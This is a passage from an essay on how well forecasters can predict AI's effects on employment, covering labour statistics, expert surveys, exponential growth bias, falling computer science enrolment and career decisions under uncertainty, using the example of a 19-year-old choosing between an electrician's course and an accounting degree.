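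In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (New York Times, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400, and used AI widely to help them. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

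Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. If AI makes reading a scan quicker, hospitals may order more scans, as in the example of the accounts office. A forecaster who correctly predicted how well AI would read images would still have needed to know about these other duties and the demand for scans.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects American employment ten years ahead. The table compares three of its projections with the jobs it later counted, in millions. The last two columns give the error of each projection and the error of a forecast that employment would not change.

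| Period | Jobs at the start | Projected | Actual | Projection's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 145.6 | 167.8 | 143.1 | 17% too high | 2% too high |
| 2010–2020 | 143.1 | 163.5 | 153.5 | 7% too high | 7% too low |
| 2012–2022 | 145.4 | 161.0 | 164.5 | 2% too low | 12% too low |

Recessions explain most of the difference between the bureau's good and bad projections. The bureau assumes the economy will be healthy in a projection's final year, but 2010 followed a financial crisis and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. There were already 162.8 million jobs in 2019, so the projection for 2020 was almost exactly on course until the pandemic began.

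A person choosing an occupation needs projections for that occupation, which are harder to make than broader ones. In 2012 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of bookkeeping clerks to grow by 11% in ten years, to about 2 million, but by 2022 there were only about 1.7 million. It expected 13% growth for accountants, whose employment held up considerably better. Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports that, across many occupations, the projections have been right about direction but have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends. Generative AI did not cause the fall in bookkeeping jobs, which happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

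### Call centres

Customer service looks easy to forecast because chatbots do much of what call centre workers do. Many analysts have listed the occupation among the most exposed to AI. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, supports them, reporting that global employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

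A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is less than 2% a year. Call centres lose many staff every year, so employers can shrink this slowly just by replacing fewer of the people who leave. Someone already in the job might barely notice the change, while someone looking for a first job would find fewer openings.

In the Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work, the industry grew. The Straits Times reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) that firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association. That is about 3% of a workforce of roughly 1.8 million. The association also counts people who do other office work for foreign clients, so its figure is not quite comparable with Revelio's. Companies in rich countries can cut costs by moving work abroad as well as by automating it, so a country that receives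 this work can gain jobs even while the world as a whole loses them.

A 2023 forecast that chatbots would reduce call centre employment would, by 2025, have been right for the world as a whole but wrong for Manila. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Employment totals would miss this drop in pay, which was the change that mattered most to these workers.

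### What forecasters expect if AI progresses rapidly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated forecasts of AI from forecasts of its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

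Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and surpasses all customer service agents and clerical workers at their jobs, while working as cheaply and reliably as people do. The descriptions covered only what AI could do, so participants had to judge how widely people would use it. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

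The participants then forecast the American economy, first based on their own expectations and then assuming the rapid scenario came true. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecasts for around 2050.

| Group | Yearly growth, expected | Yearly growth, rapid AI | Participation, expected | Participation, rapid AI |
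|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even if machines outperformed people at most tasks, the median economist expected growth to be only one percentage point higher than otherwise. Economists most often explained this by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, and they compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers. An ageing population explains part of the expected fall in labour force participation. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 after slow progress (59.2%) and after rapid progress (55.0%). They calculated that the 4.2-point difference meant roughly 10 million fewer people in the labour force.

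The medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from about 45% to 65% participation. The range extends from tens of millions of people having left the labour force to slightly more adults working or looking for work than today.

Karger and colleagues also measured where this uncertainty came from. For economic growth up to 2030, 16% of the total variance came from disagreement among economists about the effects of a given level of AI, and 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty about the effects. Learning whether rapid progress had occurred would have removed only about 5% of the variance, much as knowing the date of a new skill hardly helped in the invented accounts office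 example.

This result probably understates how much AI's pace matters. The calculation combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so any difference between them counted as uncertainty about AI's effects. Two people who accepted the same scenario may also have imagined AI with different abilities. The survey prominently displayed past economic data, which may have pulled forecasts towards historical values. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

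The participants may have underestimated AI as well. Judging by METR's task time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, AI seems to have reached the programming level of the slow scenario four years early, although test tasks are easier than ordinary work. But expecting faster progress might not have changed the participants' economic forecasts much. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger's participants did, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

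Forecasts for particular kinds of work differed more between groups. Most economists expected the number of general and keyboard clerks to fall by 2030 and the number of health and personal care workers to grow. Their forecasts for occupations had no clear relationship with a standard measure of exposure to AI. Under rapid progress, they expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from about 13% of the labour force in 2025 to 8% by 2050, while office and professional jobs stayed at about 20%. Superforecasters expected office and professional jobs to fall to 16%. The 19-year-old can't tell from these figures whether accounting or electrical work is the safer choice, partly because the figures group electricians with assembly workers, whose prospects may be quite different.

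## Whether people get enough warning to adjust

If a young accounts clerk can't tell which occupation is safer, the amount of notice she gets when one starts to shrink matters even more. Premise 3 assumes that people will have enough notice to act. The rival claim denies this, and the denial is much older than today's AI. *Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller Alvin Toffler wrote with his wife Heidi, described the distress of people who face "too much change in too short a period of time".

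Toffler was writing about how much change people can absorb, and someone can foresee a change and still be unable to cope with it. Part of his evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to events such as a divorce, a new job or a move, and found that people with many points were more likely to fall ill. Even a wedding, which couples plan in advance, scored 50 points. These were personal upheavals, so the research is only weak evidence about whether faster technology harms people. Toffler's view would have better support if workers coped worse where AI changed their jobs faster, even when their employers had told them long in advance.

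Alexander Chislenko thought that how far ahead a person can foresee change depends on the person. In the 1998 debate that Hanson organized, he argued that most people had never tried to understand how technology was changing society, and that those who tried had caught only glimpses. "For most people, this Singularity point has already arrived," he wrote. He expected a future full of more intelligent machines to confuse them about as much as the present did.

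Researchers can test whether the horizon depends on the observer by asking people who know different amounts about AI to forecast the same events. If it does, better-informed people should foresee changes further ahead. If everyone does equally badly, studying AI will not give the 19-year-old any more warning.

The science fiction writer Terry Bisson thought the great change was already over. He wrote that his mother's generation was born into a world "lit by fire, pulled by horses" and died in one where no two cities were more than a long day's journey apart. Few of them could have forecast this, and most adapted anyway, so people can evidently adjust to a great deal without foresight, though that generation had whole lifetimes to do it.

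### What the public expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants forecast METR's task time horizon at a success rate of 80%, which gives shorter horizons than the usual 50%. The longest horizon at the 80% rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

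The table shows each group's median forecast for the end of 2026 and the median year in which it expected the horizon to reach eight hours. The last two columns extend each group's forecast for 2026, assuming either that the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace or that it keeps gaining the same number of hours each month.

| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours | Same doubling time | Same monthly gain |
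|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 | 2027 | 2029 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for December and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians. All three groups probably underestimated progress. Expertise made almost no difference to these eight-month forecasts, perhaps because everyone could start from the same recent trend.

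The medians for the eight-hour mark differed by nine years. Starting from the Mythos result, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and in October 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Both dates are earlier than all three medians, but the superforecasters' median is much closer to them than the public's. The public sample in the 2022 tournament also did much worse than the other groups. These results support Chislenko's view that some people can see further than others, though even the well-informed expected the milestone too late if either pace holds.

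People also differ in how quickly they change their minds, and those who notice a change later have less warning. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. When the same people answered again nine months later, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

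Expertise is much less help in predicting changes over a whole career. The panel's experts also forecast when most panellists would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast was an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, when the 19-year-old will be 32, a 50% chance by 2050, when she or he will be 43, and a 75% chance by 2065, at age 58.

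### Why people underestimate rapid growth

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series such as a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the last, so after five more years the index would be about 22,000. Someone who added the latest increase five times would answer 613. In tasks like this, two-thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

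In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same bias in family budgets. People typically underestimate the interest rate on a loan when they know only the repayments. A buyer who pays for $1,000 of furniture at $100 a month for a year pays $200 extra, which looks like 20% interest. But she owes the full $1,000 only in the first month, so the true rate is about 35% a year. Households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. So people who are slow to recognize rapid growth may also have less money to fall back on when it affects them.

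Later experiments found ways to reduce the bias. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast studied Americans' estimates of coronavirus infections in March 2020. When they warned people against thinking of the growth as a straight line, both the estimates and support for social distancing rose. Also in 2020, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when they saw a doubling time instead of a growth rate. When the researchers asked how much time a preventive measure would gain, rather than how many infections it would avoid, the median answer was correct.

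AI forecasters could follow this advice by saying that the task time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is easier to grasp than growth of 21% a month. But the bias can't fully explain why the public expected eight-hour tasks only in 2037, since even a straight line from their own forecast reaches that level in 2029. Many respondents probably doubted that progress would continue. Such doubts are sometimes right, and people who learn to extend a curve correctly still won't know when it will flatten.

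### The course, the degree and the mortgage

American law generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A two-year retraining course takes about twelve times as long. The law does not cover smaller employers, such as a small accounts office.

Workers may see an earlier sign in their own pay. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving workers who left struggling firms. The workers' earnings began to fall behind before they lost their jobs, and in the long run they earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. In 2005 the same economists estimated that a year at a community college raised displaced workers' later earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Retraining therefore helped, but workers who finished a course could still earn less than they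 would have if they had kept their jobs.

The slow spread of AI through offices could give the 19-year-old much of the warning she needs to take an electrician's course. Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that his diffusion gap would last less than three years. If she began a two-year course when that gap opened, she would have at least a 75% chance of finishing before AI did half of all office and professional jobs. But her office might adopt AI earlier than average, and firms can stop hiring trainees long before they dismiss experienced staff.

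She also has to consider how long the training will take to pay for itself. If she starts the course in 2026, and it costs her $40,000 in fees and lost wages and then raises her pay by $10,000 a year, she will finish in 2028 and recover the cost in 2032. If she starts the degree that year instead, and it costs $80,000 and raises her pay by $12,000 a year, she will finish in 2030 and recover the cost in 2037. No one can reliably warn her eleven years ahead about demand for accountants, so the degree is a bet however carefully she studies forecasts. The course is also a bet, but she risks half as much money and would recover it five years sooner.

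The mortgage runs for 25 years but needs the least warning. If selling the flat takes six months, two months' notice and four months of savings will cover the instalments until then. But if other people in town lose their jobs at the same time, flats would take longer to sell and fetch less. A couple who had recently borrowed 90% of the price of a $200,000 flat would owe about $180,000, and if its value fell by 15%, selling it would leave them about $10,000 in debt.

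How long people need to adjust depends partly on how many others are adjusting at the same time. One bookkeeper who retrains as an electrician can probably find a place on a course and a job afterwards. If hundreds in the same region try it in the same year, some will have to wait, even if they all had plenty of warning.

### The retreat from computer science

American students have reacted to signs of change in large numbers. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment hardly changed, and health programmes at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%. The centre will publish final figures in January.

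This was the second sharp fall in a row. A year earlier, computer science had lost 7.7% of its undergraduates at four-year colleges, according to *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall*. Together, the two falls cut enrollment in the subject by nearly a fifth. Before that, it had boomed. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a young woman who, in 2022, her last year of school, received a brochure from a computing college she had never heard of and enrolled there months later.

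If AI caused the fall in computer science enrolment at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, students were slow to react. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the number of computer science undergraduates there kept rising until 2024, when it reached 672, according to MarketWatch. It fell to 555 the following year. However, total enrolment changes slowly because most students who have started a subject stay in it, so new students may have begun to turn away earlier.

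The data do not show students' reasons. *As Headwinds Abound* mentions layoffs at technology companies, questions about whether AI will take programmers' jobs, and the subject's history of ups and downs. Some students may also have moved to related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing landscape of postsecondary education* reports that nearly 80,000 students were enrolled in data science and data analytics by autumn 2025. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) found continuing interest in learning some computing.

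Students who left had evidence of a worse job market. ABC News reports that hiring of entry-level software developers has slowed, and a Stanford study listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) put the fall in entry-level employment in fields affected by AI at 19%. But *The Wire* also reports that Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% as part of a reorganization around AI, then abandoned the effort. Students who treat every such plan as a forecast will expect more job losses than occur.

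Even accurate news about today's jobs may be a poor guide for someone who will graduate in 2030. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman showed that American engineering went through cycles because students chose it when starting salaries were high. They graduated together four years later, which pushed salaries down and discouraged the next students. Computer science has had such a cycle before. The number of new majors roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, after many internet companies collapsed, but the software industry went on to grow for years. Students who stayed away in 2005 because of the crash missed a good job market from 2009 on.

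Today's students will have been right to avoid the subject if demand for graduates falls further than supply. For example, if 100 graduates used to compete for 100 junior jobs and enrolment falls by a fifth, 80 graduates will compete for the jobs that remain. If there are 90 jobs, employers will be short of graduates. If there are 50, 30 graduates will have to look elsewhere. Nobody will know the outcome until about 2030. The students' behaviour is consistent with good foresight, but also with simply following the latest hiring news, as engineering students did in Freeman's time.

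Some colleges make it easier to respond to new information. Students at Carleton College in Minnesota don't have to choose a main subject until the end of their second year. MarketWatch reports that 73 of Carleton's current final-year students chose computer science, but only 34 in the year below did. The younger group could take another year of news into account without abandoning a degree they had begun.

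### How much foresight a decision needs

The 19-year-old can choose sensibly without knowing the future of accounting, as long as she can judge whether the chance of a good outcome is above a certain threshold. Suppose the degree leaves her $100,000 better off, after its cost, if demand for accountants holds up, and $60,000 worse off if it collapses. On average she gains by starting if the chance that demand holds up is more than 37.5% (60/160). Forecasts as far apart as 50% and 80% therefore both favor starting the degree.

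The threshold is lower if she can change her mind. Suppose she could tell after a year which way demand was going, and leaving then would cost her $20,000. Starting would be worthwhile if the chance of lasting demand was above 20 in 120, or one in six. She would need much less foresight at the beginning because she could act on what she learned later. In practice, a year of job advertisements would not show for certain which way demand was going, so the true threshold would lie between one in six and the threshold if she could not change her mind.

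In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord similarly argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates when AI will transform the world, because well-informed experts disagree so much and many of them are individually very uncertain. Kokotajlo, for example, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then, and a 10% chance that it would take until well after 2050.

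Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. By "transformative" he means roughly AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He warns against picking whichever date in the range one likes best. A mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't erupt just because that is more likely. He also warns against waiting for certainty, which will probably come too late to be useful.

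Ord recommends preparing for AI to arrive early while keeping some projects that will be worthwhile only if it arrives late. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance that transformative AI will come sooner at one in five. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after they take AI into account. His list of such projects includes completing a doctorate and making a major career change.

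The electrician's course would pay for itself in 2032, and by Ord's dates there is about a three-in-four chance that transformative AI will arrive later than that. The degree would pay for itself in 2037, and the chance is slightly better than even. The chance that either will be worthwhile could be higher or lower, because demand for accountants, for example, could collapse before transformative AI arrives or continue afterward.

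His advice is harder for an individual to follow than for the people he addresses, who are trying to help the world through the transition. That group can assign some people to urgent work and others to slow work, and it benefits if either succeeds. The 19-year-old can't spend one-fifth of her life as an electrician and four-fifths as an accountant, but she can still spread her risk somewhat, for example by choosing a degree whose first two years count towards other subjects, or by borrowing only what she could repay on a lower wage.

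Such choices cost money, and poorer people can least afford them. Leaving the degree after a year helps only someone who can bear to lose $20,000. A smaller loan may mean living further from work, and part-time study lets people earn but delays the higher pay. Savings can make up for a short warning. A worker with 18 months' notice and six months of expenses in the bank can finish a two-year course, while a colleague with the same notice and no savings may have to take the first job available. In the US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, only 55% of adults said they had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses.

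The same forecast is therefore more useful to a richer household than to a poorer one. Governments can reduce the difference by paying unemployment benefits for longer or by funding courses, which gives people more time to adjust even if their predictions don't improve.

### Help from AI forecasters

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. While the contest was still running, De Neufville (2026) dropped his view, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, which he had written a year earlier. He has since begun working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

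A separate Metaculus comparison also found that the gap had almost closed. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in spring 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. However, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system.

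Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters typically score 68.9 on the benchmark ForecastBench, the best AI forecasters 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Perfect foresight earns 100, and answering 50% to every question earns 50. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. Even the best forecasts are limited, since someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to each of a series of events that all happened.

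These systems do make good forecasts much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, paid $8 to ask one whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Five minutes later it gave a 7% chance, with 212 sources. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10% depending on how she read the question, though all three could share the same mistake.

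The 19-year-old needs a different kind of forecast, one that compares what she would earn at 30 with the degree and with the course. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute think the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters.

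Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead her. Electricians might earn more at 30 than accountants partly because many electricians joined a family business, which she could not do. She would have to compare her own life with and without the course to learn what it would change. The institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game to test AI systems on such questions, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

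AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most here. Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics questions, by the end of the year.

Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from *The Economist*, asks whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can overcome. Some of the limits described earlier apply to both. An AI system can't look up a law that hasn't been written, and its contest results are weak evidence of how well it can predict decades ahead, because most contest questions have answers within months. If thousands of students asked the same system which course to take, they might crowd into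 the same occupation and make its forecast wrong.

Harford is mainly concerned about what people lose when they leave forecasting to a machine. Working through a forecast makes them consider possibilities they would otherwise miss, and people who take part in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarized. The 19-year-old could get some of this benefit by writing down her own estimate before paying for one. She might estimate how many accounting firms within an hour of her home will advertise for trainees next spring. She could check the answer within months, and if the number fell well short of her estimate, she would still have three years of the degree left to reconsider.
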